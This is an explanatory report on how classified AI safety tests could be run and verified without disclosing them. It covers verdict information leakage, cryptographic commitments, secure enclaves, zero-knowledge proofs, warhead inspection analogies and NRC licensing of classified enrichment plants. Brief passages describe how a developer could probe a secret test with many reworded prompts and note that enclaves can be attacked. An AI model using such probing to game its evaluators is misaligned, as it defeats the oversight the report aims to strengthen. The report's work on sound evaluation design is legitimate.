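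The government's case for withholding is strongest for the partners' names. It says the names come from confidential customer lists, a kind of business information that exemption 4 protects. There is also a security argument, since a list of companies with an advanced defensive tool would help attackers work out which companies lack it.

The case for withholding the framework is much weaker. The government relied partly on exemption 1, which applies only to classified information, although officials had said in August that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps they were wrong, or some passages were classified. An agency can also classify a record after someone requests it, if it hasn't officially released the record and a senior official directs the decision. In its letter, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, the government warned of "grave damage to national security", which doesn't match the standard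 for any of the three classification levels: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

The other two grounds for withholding the framework also look doubtful. Exemption 5 protects advice given before a decision, but courts have long refused to let agencies use it to hide rules they apply. The framework is dated 31 July, the day before the deadline for finishing it, so it appears to be the final text. For exemption 3, the government cited a 2015 law that protects details of cybersecurity threats and defences shared between companies and agencies. The framework is a seven-page set of procedures, which doesn't obviously qualify. No court ruling on any of these claims was publicly known by early December.

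The government's list of withheld records describes the 28 messages, dated 25 June to 17 September, as identifying partners cleared for early access to "a covered model". If the phrase means the same there as in the executive order, then by mid-September the government had treated at least one model as covered without publicly naming it.

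## Showing a result without disclosing the test

A regulator who can't read a classified test might still want proof that the agency ran it on the right model and didn't change the pass mark afterwards. Cryptography can provide part of that proof while keeping the test secret. But it doesn't hide the verdict, so the agency first has to work out how much the verdict reveals.

### How much a verdict reveals

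Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A verdict of "pass" or "fail" therefore carries at most one bit, and the labels on 300 prompts, each marked harmful or harmless, carry at most 300 bits.

The true figure is usually lower, because the reader can guess some of the answers. If she expects the label "harmful" with probability *p*, the label gives her on average

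*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. About 73% of the prompts in Anthropic's nuclear test set were harmful, which brings 300 labels down to about 250 bits. An expert who could already guess each label with 95% confidence would learn only about 86 bits from the whole set.

Even 300 bits can store fewer than 40 typed characters, but a secret can be very short. Suppose two published accounts of some component disagree, and only weapons designers know which is right. That secret is one bit long, so a single verdict can reveal it.

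Someone who chooses the questions can also learn more from each answer. If a secret number lies between 1 and 1,000, she can ask whether it is above 500, keep halving the remaining range, and know the number after ten answers. Twenty answers are enough for a million possibilities. A developer who is allowed to submit many slightly different prompts for grading can learn about the test in much the same way.

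The simplest defence is to limit the number of answers and make them coarse. An agency that gives *k* answers, each with *m* possible values, reveals at most *k* log₂ *m* bits. Ten scores from 0 to 100 reveal at most about 67 bits, while ten ratings of low, medium or high reveal at most about 16.

The agency can also add noise. If it flips the true answer to a yes-or-no question one time in four, each answer carries at most 0.19 bits. But someone who could repeat the question 11 times and take the majority answer would be right about 97% of the time, so the agency would have to give the same answer every time, even if the question were reworded. Noise is tolerable in a score, where an error of two points rarely changes a decision, but it is a bad idea in a pass-or-fail verdict, because nobody should release a model based on a result that is wrong one time in four.

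Refusing to answer can also leak information. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is a preprint on proving which model produced a chatbot's answer. It shows that if hidden values inside the model sometimes prevent a proof, the failures reveal something about those values after enough queries. Similarly, an agency that declined to comment only on secret topics would reveal which topics were secret. It would also have to refuse some harmless questions to avoid this.

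### Fixing the test in advance

A cryptographic commitment would stop an agency from secretly changing its test after seeing the result. The agency puts the questions, grading key and pass mark in a file and adds a long random number. Before the test, it runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Changing a single comma would produce a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. After the test, a cleared inspector can run the file through the formula again and check that the fingerprint matches the published one.

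The random number prevents guessing. If the agency committed to the pass mark of a 50-task test without a random number, an outsider could compute the fingerprints of all 51 possible marks and see which one matched.

An agency can also open part of a commitment and keep the rest hidden, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. For example, it could declassify one retired question and prove to an uncleared auditor that the question had been in the test all along.

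Committing to a few hundred questions takes a fraction of a second. Xia and colleagues report that committing to a model's weights in a form suitable for later mathematical proofs takes about three to nine minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights.

A fingerprint proves only that the file existed and hasn't changed. It doesn't show that the agency ran the test or that the test was sound. The agency could also publish ten fingerprints and later reveal the file behind whichever one suited it, so it would have to say in advance which one applied to which model. Even so, a fingerprint of the NSA's secret threshold would be useful, because a judge or inspector general with the right clearance could later check that the NSA had held every company to the same threshold.

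### Running the test in a sealed computer

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed using one to run a private test on a private model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how Google and several partners did so:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key.
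2. One side starts the enclave. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software running inside, and both sides compare it with the software they expect.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted, along with the code each side needs.
4. Both sides review and approve the code. Either can black out passages if a program confirms that those passages use only operations that can't send data out.
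5. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed output to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The signed record is evidence that particular software ran and produced a particular result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing fingerprints of the model and the test alongside the result. Users could then check that the model answering them is the one that passed, which would largely prevent a developer from testing one version and releasing another unnoticed.

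Google announced two pilots in August 2026, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model whose weights it keeps secret. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons that no model had processed before. The questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks and other harms. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, as weapons designers would have to when testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content. The technical report gives no scores.

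A 2024 trial involved staff from Anthropic and Britain's AISI. PySyft, software written by the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinated this trial and the others. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial protected nobody's real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that it used an old public model and five rows of a biology dataset. The trial took 28 minutes, of which moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in 2026.

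Models that fit on one graphics processor can now run in an enclave with little loss of speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a 4–8% loss on Nvidia's H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss on the newer B200 of 1–3% with careful configuration but 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. Enclaves without a graphics processor are much more expensive. Schnabl and colleagues paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor.

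The most capable models need many processors working together. Google's pilots used one, and Trask and colleagues leave larger clusters to future work.

Using an enclave also requires trusting the companies behind it. The usual assumption is that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer won't collude. In the pilots, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and signed the record of what was running, and the evaluators couldn't inspect all of its code. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which was reasonable for a pilot, but the NSA would be unwise to accept the same terms for its own attack methods.

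Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which record to trust. They admit that this weakens secrecy, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the questions.

Encrypting a classified question doesn't declassify it, so an agency still couldn't send it to an unapproved commercial cloud. The enclave would make more sense inside the government's own secure cloud, where it would mainly protect the company. Government staff could question the model but not copy its weights, which would address the suspicion that an agency might secretly keep a copy. However, code that both sides approve in advance suits a fixed list of questions better than open-ended red-teaming.

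### Proving a score mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about a calculation is true without revealing the inputs, and neither has to trust a chip manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to show that models with secret weights had reached stated scores on public questions. For a classified test, the proof would have to hide the questions too.

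The prover first commits to the weights and the questions, then writes each step of the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers and commits to the intermediate results. The checker sends random challenges, and a prover whose equations don't hold has almost no chance of answering them all correctly. The checker never repeats the full calculation. In a common method called sumcheck, checking a sum of 2ⁿ numbers takes *n* short rounds, so a sum of about a million numbers takes 20.

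In this arrangement the prover has to hold both the weights and the questions. An agency that already had both could prove a score to a regulator or the public. Unlike an enclave, though, the proof doesn't help a developer and an agency keep secrets from each other.

The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. The table gives results from Xia and colleagues' survey and three other papers: *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), *zkLLMPoT* (2026) and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026).

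| Source | Weights in the model | What the proof covered | Time to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Verifiable AI* | 7 billion | One run of the model | 6.5 minutes |
| Xia and colleagues | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 minutes |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | The main operations in one pass over 512 tokens | 2.2 minutes |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of a run with at most eight tokens | 21 minutes |

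Checking a proof is much faster, taking 2.4 seconds for the model with 7 billion weights. At 13 minutes each, proofs for 300 questions and answers would take nearly three days on one processor, and frontier models are far larger than any in the table. The time for the largest model also does not include the underlying whole-number calculation, which took more than half a day.

The computation needed to prove a model's output may fall quickly. Xia and colleagues list a company's claim to have proved the output of a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens a second on one H100. The claim comes from a blog post without peer review. If it is correct, the computation required will be a much weaker objection for mid-sized models.

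Some methods take less computation but prove less. Song's system checks a random sample of the calculation, and at its default settings a company could skip almost half the work and still pass. Song also points out that earlier full proofs cover a whole-number copy of the model. Companies run their models with rounded decimals, so the copy and the real model can give different answers.

A zero-knowledge proof can verify a calculation but not a weapons designer's judgement. It could show that she had marked 45 of a model's 50 answers useless, but not that she was right. The score on an automatically marked exam would be easier to prove. For a cyber test, the proof would also have to cover the practice network that the model attacked.

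The statement being proved can itself be the secret, as when it confirms that a model's published answer about weapon design is correct.

### Inspecting a warhead without learning its design

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for much longer. Inspectors may want to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead, but its owner can't let them learn the design. One solution is an information barrier, a machine that measures the object, keeps the data inside and displays only "valid" or "invalid". The machine is hard to trust for much the same reason as an enclave. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) explains that the owner could rig the electronics to display "valid", and the inspector could bug them to steal the data.

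In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the design at all. The inspector chooses a reference warhead, perhaps from a deployed missile, and the owner claims that the other objects are identical to it. An image made by passing neutrons through the warhead would reveal its design. So the owner, out of the inspector's sight, loads each detector with the opposite of the image. If the reference warhead would add *N*ref counts to a detector, the owner preloads *N*max − *N*ref. An identical object then brings the total to

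(*N*max − *N*ref) + *N*ref = *N*max,

the same as if nothing had stood in the beam. The random variation is also what an empty beam would produce, so the inspector sees only noise that she could have simulated at home.

The owner could cheat by preparing detectors that match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which detectors go with which object. Suppose there are *n* objects and every one except the reference is fake. The owner's chance of escaping detection is then at most

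1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*),

where *β* is the chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed. With ten objects and a *β* of 10%, the chance is 19%, and a second independent round with the same odds would cut it to about 4%. Cheating also puts the owner's secrets at risk, because a mismatch leaves part of an image on the detectors.

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea with aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. Their detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles, so they had no electronics to rig or bug. A matching object should have produced about 1,191 bubbles in each detector, with random variation of about 35. The researchers tested one matching arrangement and four altered ones, and report that the method could confirm identical objects and pick out significantly different ones. The experiment used only one beam energy and one viewing angle, so it was much simpler than a real inspection.

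*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a software prototype that uses cryptographic commitments and digital zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads under a treaty.

The physical method shows that an object matches the reference. If the reference were a dummy, even a perfect inspection would accept other dummies as genuine. A bad answer key would cause the same problem in an AI test, because a commitment, an enclave or a proof would preserve its errors. Arms inspectors at least have a plausible way to choose a genuine warhead as the reference, whereas AI evaluators have no agreed example of a dangerous model.

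### Has a classified test used any of this?

CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to research how to evaluate AI when the data, model or test must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The work will use PySyft and inform voluntary standards. NIST gives national security as one reason for confidentiality but doesn't mention classified tests. Its examples of what to measure include workers' productivity.

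*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) covers CAISI's support for classified testing and its work with OpenMined, but reports no connection between them. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect double-blind evaluation to become particularly important for cyber tests and for evaluations by government bodies, though neither evaluator in their pilots was a security agency.

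By early December, there was no public evidence that a classified test of an AI model had used a commitment, an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof. An agency could run an enclave inside a secure cloud without telling anyone, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that none has been used. A commitment would be easier to spot, because it helps outsiders only if the agency publishes the fingerprint before the test, and no agency is known to have done so.

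## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a facility whose technology is classified

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civilian regulator of American nuclear plants and materials, has to review classified information because private companies want to enrich uranium with machines whose designs are classified. Its staff can hold clearances, so they can read the files themselves instead of relying on a summary or a cryptographic proof.

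Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Existing plants do this with centrifuges, and some companies want to use lasers. Restricted Data includes information on producing enriched uranium, so much of this technology is secret even if a private company owns it. The company still needs an NRC licence. The NRC's *Orano Enrichment USA LLC (Project IKE Enrichment Facility)* (2026), an order on a proposed centrifuge plant in Tennessee, cites a 1992 law that makes the NRC the only licensing authority for enrichment plants. The NRC therefore has to judge a plant's secret parts along with the rest.

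### Clearing the people

Part 25 of the NRC's regulations covers personnel clearances. The NRC processes every employee for either a Q or an L clearance, according to eCFR's *Access Authorization*. Some may start work before they are cleared, but they can't see anything classified until then. Reviewers of Secret Restricted Data need a Q clearance.

The applicant's employees go through a similar process. Each fills in the government's standard security questionnaire and supplies fingerprints, and federal investigators check their background. The NRC grants the clearance if it finds that doing so won't endanger national security. The applicant pays the investigators' charge plus 90.2% of that charge for the NRC's own work, so if the investigators charge $3,000, the applicant pays $5,706 in total. Someone who already has an equivalent clearance from another agency can often transfer it for $95.

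Part 25 also covers people outside the company and the government who take part in a licensing hearing, so a lawyer for a plant's opponents can apply for a clearance.

### Clearing the building

An applicant that needs to handle the NRC's classified information must also get a facility clearance under Part 95 (eCFR, *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data*). The applicant sends the NRC a security plan, a floor plan and details of any foreign ownership. The NRC then inspects the site's security, unless it accepts a clearance already granted by the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the CIA.

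The company has to appoint a US citizen as its security officer. That officer and the company's senior manager must both hold clearances at the facility's level. The board can formally exclude other directors from classified information instead of having them cleared, as long as they can't influence how the company handles it.

At an AI company such as Anthropic, the chief executive helps decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A rule like the NRC's about the senior manager would at least make the chief executive eligible to read NNSA's full findings.

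Part 95 requires the company to keep secret papers in a locked steel container, with extra protection outside working hours. Equipment too large for a safe can go in a "closed area" with controlled entrances. If the company uses a "restricted area" instead, guards must patrol it at least every eight hours outside working hours. The company must report a suspected crime involving secrets within an hour, and it sends the NRC a log of lesser security lapses every month.

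Part 95 covers information only up to Secret, because the NRC may not send Top Secret information to licensees. NNSA tested Claude in a Top Secret environment, so an AI regulator that copied Part 95 would need either rules that cover Top Secret information or findings written at a lower classification level.

### Foreign owners

The NRC can't grant a facility clearance if foreign influence over the company prevents the agency from finding that the clearance is consistent with the national interest. Influence means the power to affect the company's decisions in ways that could expose secrets, even if no one uses that power. The NRC considers the threat from foreign intelligence, the risk that technology will leak, the sensitivity of the information, the extent of the influence, the company's legal record and any security agreements with the other country. The company must report significant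 changes, including changes in ownership or debt, within 30 days.

Foreign ownership doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. The French state owns most of the parent company of one applicant, Orano. An Australian company owns 51% of the applicant for a laser plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and a Canadian company owns the rest, according to NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC; (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026). The NRC accepted both applications for detailed review, but this doesn't mean it has approved the applicants' ownership.

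Foreign inspectors face a stricter limit. The NRC can authorise representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency to see relevant national security information at a plant, but this doesn't let the plant show them Restricted Data. The European Commission's AI Office would probably find it at least as hard to obtain the results of nuclear-related tests of AI models.

### Who decides what is secret

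The applicant can't decide for itself that something should be classified. Its staff mark documents using guidance from the NRC. If they believe a document is classified but no authorised official has ruled on it, they must protect it until an NRC classifier makes a decision.

The NRC can't declassify Restricted Data on its own, and under Part 95 it coordinates such requests with the Energy Department. An NRC engineer who thinks publishing one figure about a centrifuge would reassure the plant's neighbours may therefore have to leave it out of the public report.

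The rules for ordinary national security information encourage companies to challenge classifications they think are wrong, and forbid retribution against those that do. A company can take the dispute to an interagency panel. A similar right could help AI developers, although a developer told only the verdict of an evaluation would have little to challenge.

### An application in parts

An enrichment application has material for different readers, and each group sees a different share of it.

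| Material | Typical content | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The environmental report and much of the safety analysis | Anyone, through the NRC's online library |
| Sensitive but unclassified | Trade secrets, details of guards and alarms | People the NRC approves, who may include a plant's opponents |
| Classified | Designs of the enrichment machines | People with a clearance and a need to know |

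Applicants have a practical reason to keep classified material in separate volumes, because documents containing Restricted Data don't need a classification mark on each paragraph.

Applicants can also submit the parts at different times. The Paducah applicant submitted its environmental report in December 2024 and its main safety analysis in June 2025. The NRC gave it until March 2026 to describe how it would protect classified material and equipment. Orano applied in March 2026, and the NRC gave it until 21 September to submit the equivalent part. In both cases, the NRC began its detailed review before that part was due.

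This flexibility saves time, but the NRC can be well into its review before it has the full plan for protecting the technology. The risk is tolerable because the applicant can't operate the plant during the review. A late security plan would be more worrying for an AI model, since the weights already exist and someone could steal them.

### The staff's review and the public report

NRC staff review the application and write a safety evaluation report, which covers public safety and national security. They also write an environmental impact statement. The NRC publishes both documents, along with its correspondence with the applicant and the transcripts of hearings, except for the parts that its rules protect from disclosure.

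The regulations don't set the number of cleared reviewers for an application, but the NRC has estimated the work for one licence change. In June 2020, it expected its review of Centrus Energy's plan to make fuel with higher enrichment at an Ohio plant to take about 2,650 staff hours and cost about $737,000, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Accepts Crucial Advanced Nuclear Applications from Centrus, Oklo*. That is well over a year's work for one person. The estimate left out some parts of the review and didn't separate classified work from the rest. A new plant would presumably take longer to review than this change to an existing licence.

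The NRC planned to spread that work over a year. Doing it in the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for access to an AI model would have taken about 16 people working full time. An AI evaluation may need fewer hours, but an agency with only 30 days would need its cleared reviewers in place before it received the model.

The NRC is losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 full-time staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. New recruits without clearances couldn't work on the classified parts of an application until their background investigations finished.

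### The required hearing

The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing before the NRC can license an enrichment plant, even if nobody objects. In the Paducah case, a Licensing Board will hold the hearing. These boards are made up of NRC judges who have legal or technical training and are independent of the staff who reviewed the application.

If nobody has objected, only the applicant and the NRC staff are parties. The staff must file written testimony within a week of finishing both the safety and environmental reviews, concentrating on unusual features and difficult questions. States, local governments and Native American tribes can send in written statements. The judges then have three months to decide.

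They ask whether the record contains enough information to support a licence and whether the staff's review was adequate, without repeating the whole safety review. This is a modest check, but it means that technically trained people examine staff reasoning they didn't write. The public text of section 3 of Executive Order 14409 provides no comparable check on the NSA.

Anyone whose interests the plant may affect has 60 days to ask for a contested hearing. They must first identify specific objections, largely without seeing the classified information. For both plants, the NRC set up a procedure that lets potential opponents see sensitive unclassified information while they prepare. To see classified information, they would have to use a separate, slower procedure.

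Opponents are therefore more likely to object to traffic or groundwater than to a flaw in classified equipment. The NRC partly makes up for this by requiring a hearing even when nobody objects, so judges look at the application anyway. But in its August order for Orano, the NRC said it doesn't intend to hold an uncontested hearing if there is a contested one. Under a literal reading of the order, a dispute about groundwater could satisfy the hearing requirement without any judge examining the classified safety analysis. The commissioners would still make the final decision and could ask to see more, but the order appears to weaken the check on the classified material, which outsiders are least able to examine themselves.

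The NRC is also speeding up hearings. It told the judges in Orano's case to aim for a final decision within 315 days of publishing the notice, and it replaced the formal procedure that its regulations prescribe for new enrichment plants with a simpler one. A wider reform applies to contested hearings announced from 3 December 2026, including some on enrichment. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) says the agency expects the most complex hearings to take about 11 to 13.5 months. The new rules also let hearings start before the staff finish their review. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), the NRC's chief lawyer said the hearing will never be the slowest step in the process.

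### Using classified evidence

Subpart I of Part 2 governs hearings that involve classified information. Its stated aim is to protect that information with "minimum impairment of procedural rights", according to the eCFR's *Special Procedures Applicable to Adjudicatory Proceedings Involving Restricted Data*. It applies to both the formal procedure and the simpler one chosen for Orano.

Suppose residents near a planned plant argue that the NRC staff have underestimated the risk of a toxic gas leak. The staff's answer depends on a classified report about how often the machines fail. The staff must first try to make their case without the report, because every party must avoid using classified evidence where practicable. If they can't, they file an unclassified notice that describes the report's subject, its classification level and why it matters.

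The residents' lawyer and any experts they need can then apply for clearances. The NRC considers a "reasonable" number of requests and charges a fee. The judges can rearrange the hearing or suspend it while the residents wait, normally for no more than 100 days. A pause that long could be hard to fit into the new schedules. The judges in Orano's case have up to 140 days to decide which objections to hear, which leaves 175 days for everything else. A 100-day pause would use more than half of those 175 days.

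The staff must also write an unclassified statement that sets out the report's contents "as accurately and completely as possible", and give it to the residents. For example, it might read: "In tests, fewer than one machine in 1,000 failed each year. The safety analysis assumes a failure rate twice as high." The residents can suggest changes. If the judges find that the statement covers everything relevant, they exclude the secret report from the record, and both sides argue from the same public text.

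The statement would probably be enough if the residents doubted only the arithmetic. If they thought the tests had been too short, the judges would need to know how the tests were run. The judges could then admit the secret report, but only after recording why the statement was inadequate, and only if the report was clearly relevant and leaving it out would harm a party or the public interest.

Any session that discussed the report would have to exclude people without clearances. Subpart I has no separate rule for closing the hearing room, but everyone involved must still follow the laws that protect secrets. The judges need clearances too, because no NRC employee can see classified information without one.

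The residents' lawyer might never see the report. The NRC can refuse access if it isn't satisfied that access would be safe. If the report came from another agency, such as the Energy Department, that agency can block access by objecting in writing. When the judges decide how much weight to give the report, they must then take into account that the residents had no chance to rebut it. The rule doesn't specify how much less weight the report should get, so a sceptical judge might largely disregard it while another might rely on it almost completely.

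The residents would still be better off than a company that disagreed with the NSA's label for its model. They would have an unclassified account of the evidence, a chance to say what was missing, and a decision-maker who had to consider the evidence they couldn't see. Writing such accounts is also useful discipline for the agency, because it has to explain which details need protection.

After receiving all the evidence, the judges remove from the record any classified material whose removal would not harm a party or the public interest. When the case ends, the NRC cancels the clearances that it granted for the case.

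### A regulator that can read the evidence

Most importantly, the NRC decides for itself whether a secret machine is safe, using the full record, instead of asking the Energy Department for a verdict. It then publishes its reasons with the protected parts removed. Unlike an uncleared official working from another agency's summary, the people who write the public report know what was removed and whether it supports the report's conclusion.

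The public still has to trust the NRC about the withheld parts, and that trust depends on the NRC doing its own review. Critics of another recent reform fear it might not. In October 2026, the agency finalised a rule that lets companies reuse data from Energy and Defense Department projects when they apply to build commercial reactors. According to FedScoop, some commenters argued that classified restrictions on the data could let companies bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that nothing in the rule allows it to skip an independent review. The concern is reasonable, because security clearances help a regulator little if it accepts another agency's conclusions.

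Security clearances alone would help an AI regulator less than they help the NRC. A company that wants to enrich uranium knows how its machines work and must convince the NRC to get a licence. An AI developer often doesn't have the classified test results, so the regulator would need a legal right to demand them from the agency that ran the test, and cleared staff who could understand them. Without that right, the agency could decide what the regulator saw.

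The NRC can issue a single licence for building and running a plant, but it inspects the finished plant before operations begin, according to its *Application for License*, a notice for an earlier laser project. An AI regulator would also need to make an equivalent check each time a developer released a new version of a model.

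## Enrichment plants licensed on classified technology

The NRC has licensed several private enrichment plants under these rules. Two, in New Mexico and Ohio, were designed for centrifuges, and two others, both planned by Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), were designed for lasers. GLE's second plant, the Paducah plant, received its licence on 30 November 2026.

| Plant | Technology | Main application | Licence | Time taken |
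|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana Energy Services, New Mexico | Centrifuges | December 2003 | June 2006 | 30 months |
| USEC, Ohio | Centrifuges | August 2004 | April 2007 | 32 months |
| GLE, North Carolina | Lasers | June 2009 | September 2012 | 39 months |
| GLE, Paducah, Kentucky | Lasers | June 2025 | November 2026 | 17 months |

In all four cases, the design of the enrichment machines was classified.

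### The two centrifuge plants

Louisiana Energy Services planned to use centrifuges from the European company Urenco. New Mexico's attorney general and an anti-nuclear group, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), took part in the case. The rulings listed in a NIRS court brief show that much of the dispute concerned environmental issues that outsiders can argue about without a security clearance, including how to dispose of the depleted uranium left over after enrichment.

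The judges dealt with the environmental objections in separate decisions. They also held the mandatory hearing, which covered every uncontested issue, according to findings published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They therefore reviewed the rest of the application as well as the dispute about waste. Under the NRC's recent order for Orano's plant, there might be no mandatory hearing.

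The judges' last decision and the licence both came on 23 June 2006, but the commissioners didn't finish reviewing the safety-related rulings until 17 August. NIRS challenged the licence in court and lost in 2007.

USEC wanted to use a centrifuge in its plant that the Energy Department had originally developed. Local opponents asked to take part in the hearing, but the judges accepted none of their objections, so the company and the NRC staff were the only parties.

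Public documents from that period record a dispute inside the NRC. In November 2005, four employees used the agency's formal dissent procedure to challenge its policy on licensing new plants of this kind. The dispute seems to have been about how much of a design a company must settle before it gets a licence. Managers gave their final decision in July 2007, three months after USEC received its licence, and answered an appeal in January 2008.

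### A closed hearing on the first laser plant

GLE began as a subsidiary of GE-Hitachi. It wanted to build a plant near Wilmington, North Carolina, using SILEX, a laser process invented in Australia. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held four public meetings in the Wilmington area between 2008 and 2012. In January 2010, the agency invited anyone affected to request a hearing, and nobody did, according to an NRC press release. GLE and the NRC staff were therefore the only parties to the mandatory hearing.

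Early in 2012, Nuclear Engineering International reported that this hearing would be public and held in Wilmington. Instead, three judges held it on 11 and 12 July in the NRC's hearing room in Rockville, Maryland, and closed all of it to the public. One judge called this the only "practical" way to proceed, according to WHQR's *GE-Hitachi uranium enrichment final license review to be private meeting* (2012). Five days before the hearing, Tom Clements of the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a network of campaign groups, had asked the judges to open it, but they kept it closed (Clements, *Request to open evidentiary hearing on GE-Hitachi Global Laser Enrichment LLC*, 2012).

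A week later, the judges published a list of the evidence. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order (Concerning Evidence Admitted During the Proceeding)* (2012) gives the title, topic and availability of each exhibit. The topics included:

- accidental nuclear chain reactions
- chemical accidents
- how to license a design that is still changing
- how GLE would keep track of its promises to the NRC
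- the need for the plant and the alternatives to it
- environmental monitoring

The judges admitted 23 exhibits from GLE. Three were Secret Restricted Data: a chapter of the safety analysis, and GLE's testimony and slides on the first accident topic. Two more contained trade secrets or security details. The other 18 were public, including all of GLE's testimony on the last four topics in the list.

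The judges could therefore have heard much of the case in public. But some of the NRC staff's exhibits on those four topics also contained restricted pages, so the judges would have had to clear the room occasionally, and a witness might have accidentally disclosed restricted information. Closing the whole hearing was easier and safer, but it shut the public out of discussions about whether the country needed the plant.

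The difficulty of protecting the restricted evidence also delayed the decision. The judges had hoped to decide in August, but the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Notice of Expected Date of Initial Decision* (2012) postponed the decision to September. They approved the licence on 19 September, and the NRC staff issued it six days later.

Outsiders could still read a public version of the staff's safety report, check the economic case for the plant, and read some of the judges' questions. In the first question, which appears in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff Responses to the Licensing Board’s Initial Questions Regarding the SER* (2012), the judges observed that much of the plant, apart from the laser process, resembled others the NRC had already licensed. Outsiders couldn't judge the safety of that process, but they could see a list of the documents that dealt with it and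 the reasons these were secret. No comparable list exists for any classified test of an AI model.

### The physicists' petition

Many physicists worried more about other countries copying the technology than about accidents in Wilmington. Laser enrichment might need less space and energy than centrifuges, which could make a secret plant harder to find. Physics World's *US physicists call for change in nuclear licensing* (July 2010) reported that the American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body for American physicists, wanted the NRC to review this risk before licensing laser enrichment plants.

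The society filed a formal petition that November. It asked the NRC to require every company applying to build an enrichment plant, or a plant for reprocessing used nuclear fuel, to assess the proliferation risks of building and running it, meaning the risks of spreading the ability to make nuclear weapons.

The petition and the NRC's answers appear in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013). The society had four main arguments:

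1. The law already requires the NRC to consider whether a licence would harm "the common defense and security".
2. The NRC's rules on guards, uranium accounting and exports each deal with part of the risk, but nobody puts the parts together. Important questions could go unanswered, such as whether someone could run a similar plant undetected, or whether it needs unusual components that governments could track.
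3. A successful commercial plant might itself encourage other countries to try the technology.
4. An assessment was feasible. GLE had already carried out its own without revealing secrets, delaying the project or adding much to its cost.

The NRC received responses from 2,389 people and organisations. Most were identical emails supporting the petition. Another 50 were individual letters in favour, and two letters opposed it.

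The NRC refused, arguing that the State Department and other agencies, not companies, have the intelligence needed to judge which countries might want a technology or be able to copy it. In 1999 the government had already assessed the proliferation risk of bringing SILEX from Australia. The NRC also pointed to its own rules against the theft of uranium and classified designs. It knew of no enrichment technology too small to detect, and GLE's plant would occupy nearly 100 acres.

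The NRC was right that a company would write a poor assessment, and a company seeking a licence would also have an incentive to play down the risk. But this objection only concerns who writes the assessment, and the society had said it didn't presume to know the best method. One commenter suggested that the NRC seek the views of the security agencies and employ staff who could evaluate them. The NRC replied that it already talked to those agencies regularly, but those conversations don't produce a document that a judge, even one with a clearance, can question.

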